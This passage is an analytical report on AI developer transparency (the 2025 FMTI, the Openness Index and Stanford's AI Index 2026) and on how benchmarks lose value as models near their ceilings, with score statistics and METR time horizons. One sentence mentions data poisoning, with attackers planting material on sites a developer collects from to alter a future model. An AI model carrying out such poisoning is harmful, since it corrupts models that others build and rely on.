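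Six companies appear in all three editions. Their average score rose from 35.8 in 2023 to 53.8 in 2024, then fell to 43.0 in 2025, so they lost more than half of their gain but stayed about seven points above their 2023 average. AI21 Labs and Amazon account for all of that remaining improvement. The average for the other four (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) rose from 44.5 to 51.8, then fell to 38.3, which is below its 2023 level, although two of the four scored higher in 2025 than in 2023. Meta and OpenAI were the most transparent of the six in 2023 and the least transparent in 2025.

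### Facts that companies stopped disclosing

Comparing what a company disclosed in 2024 and in 2025, regardless of its scores, gives better evidence of a decline. Wan and colleagues give examples from several companies.

OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and gave no answer in 2025, although nine of the thirteen companies disclosed theirs. It also became less specific about how it enforces its usage policies. The system card for GPT-4 (a document on a model's testing and safety) described automated classifiers, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans. The equivalent passage for o3 mentions only that the model can refuse to use its image generator if a request may break the rules.

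In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens. It also disclosed the training compute (6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations), energy use (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours) and carbon emissions (200 to 300 tonnes). It gave none of these figures for its 2025 model. On environmental impact, it referred instead to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes.

Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4. Its report for Llama 2 listed the kinds of behaviour that Meta wanted to restrict, such as help with crime and unqualified medical advice, but Meta released no similar list for Llama 4. It also stopped disclosing the stages and objectives of training and the instructions it gave to people who produced data.

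One of the examples about Meta is less convincing. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025 it disclosed the type of chip, the H100, and a total of 7.38 million chip-hours, but not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues count this as a partial loss, but the total hours are more useful than the number of chips for estimating how much computing went into the model.

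Mistral's fall involves a change of model as well as a loss of information. In 2024 the company filed a report on the open-weight Mistral 7B. In 2025 the team scored Mistral Medium 3, which is closed, and Mistral's upstream score fell from 15 to zero. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that a company choosing its own flagship might pick its most transparent model. If Mistral did so in 2024, that year's score overstated the company's transparency, and part of the fall is a correction.

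The scores also don't always reflect a loss of detail. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025 it reported "about 1,500 processors", split roughly 60 to 40 between the two makers, without affecting its score. Amazon lost only two points overall, but it no longer publishes its rules for numbering and replacing model versions. A year earlier it had promised customers notice of new versions and time to switch.

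These examples are not a complete count, and Wan and colleagues do not weigh them against facts that companies disclosed for the first time. For example, IBM and Writer answered a new question in 2025 about the cost of building their models, which IBM put at $10 million and Writer at $7–8 million. IBM was also the only company to name its sources of licensed data.

The evidence that transparency fell is therefore strong for Meta and OpenAI, which still filed reports but left out specific facts they had disclosed before. There is some evidence of a fall at AI21 Labs, which remained one of the more open companies, and at Mistral, subject to the reservation about its flagship. Amazon's, Anthropic's and Google's scores fell too little to support much of a conclusion. IBM and Writer became more open, although the new rules and sample answers probably helped their scores. A decline at several important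 developers is thus more plausible than a uniform decline across the industry, and 17 points is not a good estimate of either.

### The next edition

The FMTI team does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December 2026. Stanford CRFM presents the December 2025 results as current on the project's page. The paper by Wan and colleagues appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, but it is the 2025 edition.

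Wan and colleagues expect transparency scores for training data to rise in the next edition, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of that data. They wrote the 2025 indicators partly to match the EU's template for the summary. If the team keeps those indicators and publishes separate results for returning companies, the next edition will allow a much more reliable comparison than 58 against 40.

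## Are the most capable models the least transparent, and why do developers withhold information?

Among eight prominent developers, those with stronger models tend to have slightly higher overall FMTI scores, so the most capable models are not the least transparent by that measure. The claim that they are looks stronger for training data and computing, about which the leading companies disclose very little. It also looks stronger if the comparison includes IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which are far more open but do not make the most capable models.

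### The evidence in the AI Index

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the April version of the AI Index's first chapter, confirms the original count of 80 out of 95 models without training code. The later copy adds seven models but counts only one of them as lacking code. It counts the other six as neither open-source nor unreleased, probably because Epoch AI had not established their status. The drop from 84% to 79% therefore does not show that developers became more open.

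Neither percentage is much evidence of a link between capability and transparency. If about four-fifths of all notable models come without training code, its absence can't distinguish the best models from the rest. Of the thirteen companies in the 2025 FMTI, only IBM released code that outsiders could use to train and run its model.

Chapter 3 of the AI Index cites chapter 1 for a higher figure, that over 90% of notable industry models were released without code, but chapter 1 doesn't contain it. In the April data, the share could exceed 90% only if at least 79 of the 80 models without code came from industry. In the revised data, it could be at most 87% (81 of 93). The editors may have confused the over-90% figure with chapter 1's statement that industry produced over 90% of notable models.

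The missing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times are better evidence because they concern the largest models. Stanford HAI adds that American developers have not directly reported their training compute, so it is hard to confirm that their models still use more compute than Chinese ones. But the chapter names only three companies and does not compare what they disclose with what developers of weaker models disclose.

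Wan and colleagues come closer to testing the link. They write that developers are most opaque about compute for the models that probably used the most of it, according to Epoch AI's estimates, but publish no calculation to support this. Anthropic and OpenAI earned no points for compute, but neither did the much smaller Mistral and Midjourney. The comparison is also partly circular, because the estimates that Epoch AI infers from benchmark scores already assume that a better model used more compute.

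### The Openness Index

The AI Index also cites the Openness Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched in December 2025. It covers individual models, not companies. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* describes a scale of 18 raw points, which the firm converts to a score out of 100:

- **Availability** (6 points) covers access to the weights and the terms of the licence.
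- **Training data** (6 points) covers what the developer discloses or shares, and on what terms. The firm scores the data for the main training run and for later adjustment separately, then averages the two.
- **Method** (6 points) covers technical details and training code.

A closed model gets two points for being available through an API, or one if the API limits which of the model's tokens customers can see. It can therefore score 11 or 6 out of 100 even if its developer discloses nothing about its training.

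In chapter 3, Stanford HAI misreports the scores of most leading models as "between 2 and 16 out of 100". The chart beside the text shows raw points out of 18, so the correct range is 11 to 89 out of 100. The median of the fourteen models is 39. Thirteen of them are open-weight, and the only closed one is Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so the chart can't show whether the most capable closed models are less transparent than others.

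On Artificial Analysis's full leaderboard in December 2026, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 nano and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest score, 6, which is equivalent to a single raw point. Models from three research organisations, the Allen Institute for AI, the Swiss AI Initiative and the Institute of Foundation Models, shared the top score of 89. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 83.

The most open models perform well but are not the best. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, Stanford HAI reports a score of 78% for the Allen Institute's OLMo 3. Models from Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google scored between 91% and 96%. These scores give some support to the claim that the most capable models are the least transparent, at least about training.

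The FMTI can rank models differently from Artificial Analysis's Openness Index because it also covers risks, usage policies and monitoring. OpenAI's o3 scored 35 on the FMTI and Meta's Llama 4 scored 31. On the Openness Index, Llama 4 Maverick had five raw points in the AI Index's chart and o3 had one.

### Eight developers compared

The AI Index gives March 2026 Arena scores for eight developers that also have FMTI scores, which allows a simple test of whether the developers with the most capable models are the least transparent. The table also shows each developer's points on two groups of FMTI indicators, calculated here from the percentages that Wan and colleagues publish. The 26 indicators on data and compute cover how the company acquired its training data, the properties of that data, and computing. The ten on risk cover the model's risks and the measures built into it to reduce them.

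| Developer | Arena score, March 2026 | FMTI score, 2025 | Data and compute (of 26) | Risk and mitigation (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1,503 | 46 | 3 | 7 |
| xAI | 1,495 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 1,494 | 41 | 5 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 35 | 1 | 7 |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 32 | 7 | 2 |
| Mistral | 1,416 | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta | 1,335 | 31 | 7 | 1 |

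The rank correlation between the eight companies' Arena and FMTI scores is about +0.38. A rank correlation measures how far two lists agree on order, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse, so it would be negative if the most capable models were the least transparent. The squared differences between each company's two positions add up to 52, and the standard formula then gives 1 − (6 × 52) / (8 × 63) ≈ +0.38.

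With only eight companies, this is weak evidence of a positive link. The correlation would have to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A single company can also change it a lot: it rises to +0.82 without xAI and falls to +0.07 without Anthropic. But leaving out any one company never makes it negative, so these scores don't support the claim as the AI Index words it.

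The FMTI scores are also for older models, from around the middle of 2025, such as Claude 4 and Grok 3, while the Arena scores are for each company's best model the following March. Arena scores come from votes on chat answers, which are only one measure of capability. Only Google, OpenAI and Meta filed their own FMTI reports, which gave them an advantage.

The relationship reverses for data and compute, where the rank correlation with Arena scores is −0.29, or −0.71 without Mistral. The four leading developers average 2.5 of the 26 points, and the other four average 4.5. The direction fits the claim that the most capable models are the least transparent, but every company in the table scores near the bottom of the scale.

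The table leaves out IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, for which the AI Index doesn't give Arena scores. IBM earned all 26 data and compute points, Writer 18 and AI21 Labs 13. If their models ranked below all eight in the table, which is likely, adding them would change the correlation between capability and overall FMTI scores from +0.38 to −0.46, which would support the claim that the most capable models are the least transparent.

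That contrast may be due to customers rather than capability, since all three companies sell mainly to businesses. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask what went into the model. IBM advertises its models by contrasting them with ones trained on pirated data. Someone choosing a chatbot has less use for such information. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling only to businesses earn about five times as many upstream points as the others. Amazon is in the same group but scored only 39 overall, so having business customers doesn't guarantee openness.

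### More about risk, less about data

Overall scores can hide secrecy about training. Anthropic and OpenAI both earned 60% of the points on risks and 80% on mitigations, but none on compute or the properties of their training data. Their system cards describe tests for dangerous abilities in some detail but give little information about what the model learned from. A publisher wondering whether these companies had used its articles would therefore not find them open, even though they are relatively open about safety testing.

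The pattern doesn't hold for every leading company. xAI scored no points on risks or mitigations, and Google scored only three out of ten. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba did not name the outside parties they hire to assess risk.

It is unclear whether the gap between what developers disclose about risk and what they disclose about training data has grown in 2026. The FMTI team has not scored this year's system cards, and the Openness Index doesn't cover risk. Longer safety sections would not settle the question, because a longer system card can still omit the size of the training data.

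### What developers withhold

Data properties have the lowest average of the FMTI's larger topics:

| Topic | Average share of points | What the thirteen companies disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data properties | 15% | Eight disclose nothing about size, languages or subjects, and give no outside access |
| Usage data | 25% | Writer, IBM and Anthropic earn more than half the points; no one else earns more than a fifth |
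| Compute | 26% | Only IBM and Writer give the amount used, or the energy and water |
| Impact | 29% | IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs earn most of the points |
| Data acquisition | 31% | OpenAI earns one point of twelve; Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earn none |

Companies are much more open about matters that customers or courts are likely to ask about, averaging 69% for acceptable-use policies and 75% for safeguards after release. Terms of use can protect a developer in a lawsuit by setting out who is liable for what, and a list of changes helps customers keep their software working.

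Environmental figures are especially scarce. Ten of the thirteen companies disclose nothing substantial about the impact of training. Among large American technology companies, only Meta and IBM disclose substantial information. Meta's total for Llama 4 depends on the definition of emissions. It estimates 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent based on the electricity grids where it trained the model, but zero after counting its purchases of renewable energy.

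Some companies publish the environmental impact of an average request instead. This is useful for comparing models, but readers can't work out the total without the number of requests, which most companies don't publish.

Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI also do not disclose in their privacy policies whether or how they remove a person's data from their training material after a deletion request. Users therefore cannot tell from these policies whether deleting a chat history affects future models.

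### Open weights and missing data

With a model's weights, an outsider can count its parameters, examine its design, run it on private computers and adapt it. This is why Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earn 75% of the FMTI's points for information about the model, while Google, OpenAI and xAI earn none. But the weights don't include a list of the documents used in training, and in general nobody can reconstruct a complete list from them. The developer has to publish that list separately, along with the computing used and any risk tests.

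The five developers of open-weight models average 50 on the FMTI, and the eight closed developers average 35. Without the three top scorers (IBM and AI21 Labs among the open developers, Writer among the closed), the averages are almost equal, at 29.7 and 29.6. In the small group that remains, open weights are no guide to a company's overall transparency.

DeepSeek, for example, earned no points on four of the six main topics concerning use after release. Similarly, when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the Openness Index, it described OpenAI's gpt-oss models as having open weights and a permissive licence but "minimal disclosure otherwise". In the AI Index's chart, the larger gpt-oss model gets all six points for availability and one of the twelve for data and method.

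A claim to have published "the training data" can also be incomplete. *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026), a guide for a European database of open AI models, distinguishes the data for a model's initial training from the data for fine-tuning, which prepares the model for a role such as assistant. Developers often publish the fine-tuning data but keep the initial data private. The initial data usually includes huge collections of web pages, so it raises most of the questions about copyright and personal information.

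### Developers' reasons

Companies most readily cite competition as their reason for withholding information. Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 of the 100 FMTI indicators, calling the information proprietary and citing "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose information for 33 indicators. Google did the same for 30, sometimes adding a more specific reason.

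Google's most detailed argument is for withholding compute figures. It told the FMTI team that disclosing the number of operations, together with the parameter count and a description of the data, could reveal its approach to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer the model. It judged that these risks outweighed the benefit of publishing exact figures.

Developers have some reason to worry that disclosing training figures would help competitors. Training a common language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so anyone who knows two of the three totals (operations, parameters and tokens) can estimate the third. If a company disclosed 100 billion parameters and 6 × 10^24 operations, a competitor could work out that it had trained on about 10 trillion tokens. But this is mainly a reason not to publish all the figures together. A rounded compute total alone would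 reveal much less, particularly since outsiders already estimate it.

Google gave a different reason, the risk of data poisoning, for withholding information about its training data. An attacker who knows which websites a company collects data from could plant material there to change how a future model behaves. This is a reasonable argument against publishing a detailed list of sources in advance, but a poor one against disclosing the total amount of data or the share in each language.

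Copyright is another likely reason. Wan and colleagues suggest it, pointing to lawsuits against several developers, though it is not among the reasons they report from Google or Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one of these lawsuits, Bartz v. Anthropic. A list of data sources could help other rights holders decide whether to sue, so a company's lawyers have an obvious reason to advise against publishing one. This would explain secrecy about data much better than secrecy about energy or chips.

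Wan and colleagues also suggest that liability is one reason companies say little about risk. Good capability results help sell a model, but a published account of its dangers could help someone harmed by it to sue. Nearly all the companies published capability results, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) assessed risks before release and published the results when the model was released.

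Cost and difficulty are partly valid reasons for withholding information. Collecting a hundred answers takes staff time, and Google pointed out that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impact. Without a standard, companies' figures are hard to compare, but a company could still publish an estimate and explain its method. Google also treats the total cost of building a model as confidential business information.

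Artificial Analysis accepts that competition and safety can be good reasons to withhold information, and that some data may be suitable for training but not for publication. It therefore doesn't treat a score of 100 as the ideal for every model.

### Can other companies copy IBM and Writer?

IBM and Writer disclose much of what the others withhold, which counts against these reasons. Both earned every point on compute, and Writer did so without releasing its model's weights, so a company can keep its product closed and still report the resources it used. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mostly on how much a company prioritizes it, because companies facing the same laws and broadly similar conditions score from 14 to 95.

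This reply shows that disclosure is possible, but not that Google or OpenAI would lose as little from it as IBM does. IBM puts the cost of its Granite model at $10 million, including $4 million for data and $2 million for the final main training run. A model built on that budget is unlikely to contain many secrets a leading lab would want. A company spending far more to stay slightly ahead of three rivals has more to lose from disclosure. IBM and Writer also gain more from openness if their customers choose them for it.

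DeepSeek is a better test because its R1 model, which the FMTI team scored, came within five Arena points of the best American model in February 2025, according to Stanford HAI. DeepSeek earned four of the nine points on compute, for disclosing the length of the final training run, the chips, who owned the computers and how the company divided computing internally. Anthropic and OpenAI earned none. A developer near the front of the field can therefore publish basic facts about computing, at least if it sees an advantage in doing so. But DeepSeek was much less open about data and published almost nothing about risk.

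The large American companies may be content with middling transparency scores. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, ranked between fourth and ninth in the FMTI, and DeepSeek took the sixth place in that range. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures, but OpenAI and Anthropic received the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators.

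If that explanation is right, pointing to IBM's example won't change much. A leading company would disclose more only if its customers insisted on the information or the law required it from competitors too. Such a law would weaken the competitive argument for secrecy, because no company would be giving away its figures alone.

### What outsiders cannot do

Blankvoort's guide for the European Open Source AI Index matches four kinds of training data disclosure to four uses. A list of sources helps rights holders check whether a developer used their work. The exact mixture of data helps researchers study why a model behaves as it does, and the filtering method helps them repeat the training. The full dataset lets others develop the model further.

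Even the European index can overstate how useful a disclosure is, because any one of the four is enough to satisfy the criterion. A developer could satisfy it by publishing its filtering method, without telling a novelist whether her books were in the collection.

Without training code and data, outside researchers cannot reproduce a model. Tests of the finished model may reveal a bias or a dangerous ability, but they usually can't establish whether it came from the original data, later training or an interaction between the two. Stanford HAI says that missing information also makes developers' safety claims harder to check. Nor can researchers search the training data directly for test questions that the model has already seen.

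Missing usage figures cause a separate problem. Researchers can survey workers and companies about AI, but the developer has the most direct record of what people ask a model to do and how often. Without that record, economists have to estimate the effects on particular occupations from samples. A regulator deciding whether a rare failure matters also needs to know how many conversations there are, and whether the failure happens once in a thousand of them or once in a billion.

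Investors and competitors have trouble judging the economics of a model. A company pays the large cost of training before the model earns anything, so the return depends on how much the company spent and how long customers keep using the model. Wan and colleagues consider the total cost very difficult to estimate from outside the company.

Independent estimates can fill some of the gaps. Stanford HAI estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 36 times what Meta reported for Llama 4. The comparison is informative even if the estimate is far off, but the two figures may not count the same things.

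Such estimates are also hard for readers to check. The April version of chapter 1 states that a year of GPT-4o's water use might exceed the drinking water needs of 12 million people. The later copy from Stanford HAI gives 1.2 million. The first figure probably had a misplaced decimal point, but a reader with only the April chapter had no total from OpenAI to check it against.

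## What happens to a benchmark when models reach its ceiling?

Once the best models get nearly every question on a test right, their scores no longer show which model is better or how far ahead it is of last year's, even though the models may still differ a great deal.

Several tests in the AI Index 2026 had reached their ceiling by early 2026 or were close to it. The best model had solved about 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so that benchmark was not one of them, even though the Index's best-known coding result is "near 100%" on it.

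### The statistics of a high score

A benchmark score is an estimate, because another set of questions of the same kind would give a slightly different result. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error (roughly, how far the score typically lies from the model's true success rate) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a score of 77% has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 500), or 1.9 percentage points. At 95%, the standard error is 1.0 point. Scores therefore get more precise near the ceiling, but the room for improvement shrinks faster, from 23 points (about 12 standard errors) at 77% to five points (about five standard errors) at 95%.

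The table compares two models on 500 equally hard tasks. In every row the better model's odds of solving a task are 1.78 times the weaker model's, so its real advantage is always the same.

| Weaker model | Its standard error | Better model | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.2 | 64.0% | 14.0 | 4.5 |
| 77% | 1.9 | 85.6% | 8.6 | 3.5 |
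| 95% | 1.0 | 97.1% | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 99.4% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If two models' scores differ by less than about two standard errors, the difference could easily be luck. An advantage that is obvious when the weaker model scores 50% would probably go unnoticed when it scores 95%.

Comparing two models task by task helps a little, since both face the same questions, but models near the ceiling disagree on few tasks. Suppose one model solves ten tasks that the other fails, and fails four that the other solves. Only those 14 tasks distinguish them, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

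Scores can also bunch together well below the ceiling. The ten best models on SWE-bench Verified scored between 70.8% and 76.8% in February 2026, according to Stanford HAI. The difference between two independent scores in that range has to be about 5.4 points to be statistically significant, and the leader was one point, or five tasks, ahead of the next model. But the top score was still 23 points below the maximum. The models were hard to tell apart because they were about equally good at these tasks, so a harder test of the same kind might not have separated them either.

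### Ceilings below 100%

Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can reach by answering correctly. If the answer key is wrong for 25 of 500 questions, a perfect model scores 95%. A model at 93% is then two points below the real ceiling, although it appears to be seven below. A model at 98% must have matched some of the wrong answers, which is a reason to suspect that they were in its training data.

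MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge with over 12,000 questions, may have a ceiling of this kind. The 15 best models in the AI Index all score at least 87%, and ten of them fall between 87.0% and 87.8%. Even with so many questions, a 0.8-point gap falls just short of statistical significance. The test can still distinguish some of the best models, since the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is clearly ahead at 91.2%.

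On TaxEval, a test of over 1,500 tax questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led in early 2026 with 77.1%. The top 15 models were all within about three points of one another, and they included a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Models improved greatly on most other tests over that period. Either they made almost no progress on tax, or something in the questions or the grading keeps good answers from scoring much above 77%. The scores fit both explanations, so someone has to read the questions that every model gets wrong to find out which is right.

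### Scores as a share of human performance

The AI Index's overview chart shows the best model's score on each test divided by a human score on the same test. A value of 105% means the model scored 5% higher than the human baseline. The shares below are calculated from the scores and baselines in Stanford HAI's chapter.

| Benchmark | Best score | Human baseline | Best score as a share of the baseline | Highest possible share |
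| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.0% | 81.2%, expert validators | 115% | 123% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 88.2% | 88.6%, best human expert | 99.5% | 113% |
| OSWorld (tasks on a computer) | 66.3% | About 72%, computer science students | 92% | 139% |
| GAIA (tasks for an assistant) | 74.5% | 92% | 81% | 109% |

Scaling scores to a human baseline lets very different tests share a chart, but it hides how far above the baseline each test's scores can go. A perfect score would be 139% on OSWorld and only 109% on GAIA. The baselines also differ in difficulty, since the best human expert is a much higher standard than a typical student. On OSWorld, a model could outscore the students and still fail a quarter of the tasks.

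The chapter also lists AIME, the American mathematics competition, among the tests on which models have reached or approached human level. The four AIME 2025 scores mentioned earlier, which range from 91% to 96%, are weak evidence of which of those models is best. The test has 30 problems, so a score of 95% on a single run has a standard error of about four points.

The SWE-bench Verified figure appears to be on the same scale. In the first takeaway of the full report, Stanford HAI writes that performance rose from 60% to "near 100% of meeting the human baseline". The chapter describes a rise from about 60% to "close to 100%", in a paragraph about human baselines. A version of the takeaway on the news site OODA Loop omits the baseline, so a reader would naturally conclude that models now solve nearly all the tasks.

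Models did not solve nearly all of the tasks at the time. In the same chapter, GPT-5.1 solves about 76.3% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 just over 77%, and the leader of the February 2026 ranking 76.8% (384 of 500). Neither the chapter nor its appendix includes the human baseline. If the chart used a best score of about 77%, and "near 100%" means at least 95% of the baseline, the baseline would be between 77% and 81% of tasks. The starting figure of 60% would then be between 46% and 49% of tasks.

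This is an inference, but the other reading contradicts the chapter's ranking. The difference also matters for judging the test, because SWE-bench Verified could still record a large improvement at 77% but none at 100%.

Humanity's Last Exam was further from its ceiling, in the range where a test is about as informative as it will ever be. The best score rose from under 10% to 38.3% in a year, with a standard error of about 0.9 points on 2,700 questions.

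### Ratings without a maximum

Arena can't fill up in the same way, because the ratings it calculates from people's votes have no upper limit.

The leading models have nevertheless become hard to separate. In early 2023, OpenAI's best model was 205 points ahead of Google's, which means it would have won about 76% of votes between the two by the chess formula given earlier. A year before the 2026 edition, the gap between the first and fourth of the top four companies' models was 97 points, so the first would have beaten the fourth 64% of the time. By March 2026 the gap was 22 points, which lowered the expected win rate to 53%.

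From direct votes alone, it takes about 1,000 votes to confirm a 53% win rate, and it would take over 450,000 to confirm the one-point gap between xAI and Google. Arena needs fewer direct votes because it also uses each model's results against all the others. Even so, Stanford HAI notes that the margins of error overlap for many of the top 15 models.

If both answers are correct, or both are too technical for the visitor to judge, the visitor may choose based on tone and layout. More votes wouldn't fix this, because Arena's ratings would still be precise but would measure something other than accuracy.

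### The same tests in December 2026

The AI Index describes early 2026, and several of its tests have quickly become dated. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 of the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score. The Intelligence Index no longer includes GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, AIME 2025 or MMLU-Pro, which are now listed as legacy tests. A legacy test is not necessarily saturated, since a firm can also drop a test because it has faults or its answers have leaked. Saturation is the likely reason for GPQA Diamond, on which the best score in 2025 was 93%.

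Newer tests have been replaced too. The AI Index used version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a model can do jobs such as compiling code through a text-only command line. Artificial Analysis now uses version 4.0 and lists version 2.1 as legacy. It has also replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a 1,000-question test called HLE-Diamond, less than a year after the best score on the original was 38.3%.

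FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, went from hard to nearly saturated in about the same time. According to the AI Index, the best model solved 31.3% of the benchmark's hardest tier at the end of 2025. In April 2026, Stanford HAI wrote that FrontierMath "is designed to stay difficult". *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) gives a score of 94% by September 2026, though that figure may not be for the hardest tier.

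ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar environments, stayed difficult for even less time. Frontier models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to the company's models.

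Scores on the Remote Labor Index are still far below its ceiling. The benchmark measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for the next-best models, so the test separates models well.

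### Running out of long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which has no fixed maximum. A model with a five-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours.

This measure has a ceiling too, because METR can estimate horizons reliably only within the range of its task lengths. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Models later passed that length, and Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that the set contained few very long tasks, and that METR had guessed the human time for many of those instead of measuring it.

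Near its ceiling, an ordinary benchmark gives a precise score that no longer separates models, whereas METR's measure gives a large number with a wide margin of error. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is over 12 times the lower end, or about 3.6 doublings.

METR has since added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and its doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the interval for Opus 4.6 covered more than a year of progress. The full title of their November update adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

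Some of that difficulty comes from work whose quality is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a story in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new open-ended tasks. In one, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks are small and unusual, but the results suggest that the 27-hour figure may not apply to all work that takes a person 27 hours.

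Task difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about two to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a horizon that doubles steadily doesn't necessarily mean steady progress in ability.

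Percentages have the same weakness. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a benchmark can usually rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. On this view, the 30-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam shows that models improved at answering such questions, but not whether they improved more than in the year before. That seems right for a single test, and it makes the AI Index's comparisons of how fast models improve on different tests hard to interpret.

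### Replacing a full test

The most common response to saturation is a harder test. MMLU-Pro replaced MMLU in 2024 with ten possible answers per question, which cut models' scores by 16% to 33%. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo grew from about one point to nine. But within two years, scores on the new test had bunched together too, and harder questions take more expert time to write and check. A test can also be too hard to distinguish between models, as when they all score 1%.

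Testers can make scoring stricter without writing new questions. In GDP.pdf, one of Artificial Analysis's nine tests, a model must pass every check on an answer to get credit. If each task has 20 independent checks and a model passes each check 97% of the time, it completes only 54% of tasks. Stricter scoring also magnifies mistakes by the people who write the checks. If 1% of checks are impossible to pass, even a perfect model fails 18% of tasks.

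In mathematics, a related option is to grade the reasoning as well as the answer. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, scores in the AI Index range from 7.1% to 91.9%, even though leading models were close to the maximum on final answers. An automated grader's scores correlated strongly with those of human experts, at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The benchmark's creators still recommend human checks for important results.

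Private questions are harder to leak or train on. Five of the nine tests in version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index are private, and they carry 60% of the weight. But outsiders can't check the private questions for errors and have to trust the tester. The questions also aren't completely secret, since testing a closed model usually means sending them to its developer's servers.

Fresh questions avoid much of that problem. MathArena tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place, and CaseLaw v2 uses court decisions from after most models' training. But a new competition may be easier or harder than the last. The best accuracy on MathArena rose from about 83% in November 2025 to 97% in December, and it is hard to know how much of that increase came from better models.

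Benchmarks made of long tasks take a lot of skilled work to prepare. Suppose a tester wants 50 tasks of 27 hours each, and has three people do every task to find out how long it takes. That is 4,050 hours of work, or about two years for one full-time employee, before any model is tested. At current rates of progress, the tasks might be too easy by the time they are ready.

Harder benchmarks usually have fewer tasks, so their scores have larger errors. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in Artificial Analysis's version, and the hard physics test CritPt v2 has 40. At a score of 50%, a single run has a standard error of about six points on Terminal-Bench and eight on CritPt. Artificial Analysis runs each task three or five times, which reduces the error from a model's inconsistency but not the error from having so few tasks. A harder test can therefore leave much more room for scores to rise than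 an old one and still fail to show which of two good models is better.

Tests based on paid work, like the Remote Labor Index, are easier to connect to economic value. A client can say whether a finished design or report is acceptable. But these tests often have no answer key, so people have to judge each result, and their standards may differ. The mix of projects also strongly affects the score.

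All of these tests examine a model working alone. Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson, who is on the AI Index's steering committee, have proposed "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. These are closer to how most people use AI, and they can show whether a model is helpful or easy to understand. They are also slow. Researchers have to recruit participants, usually with a comparison group that works without the model, and someone who has already done a task can't repeat it as a beginner. The result also depends on the participants' skill, and companies may replace the model before the study is finished.

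### Saturated tests and solved abilities

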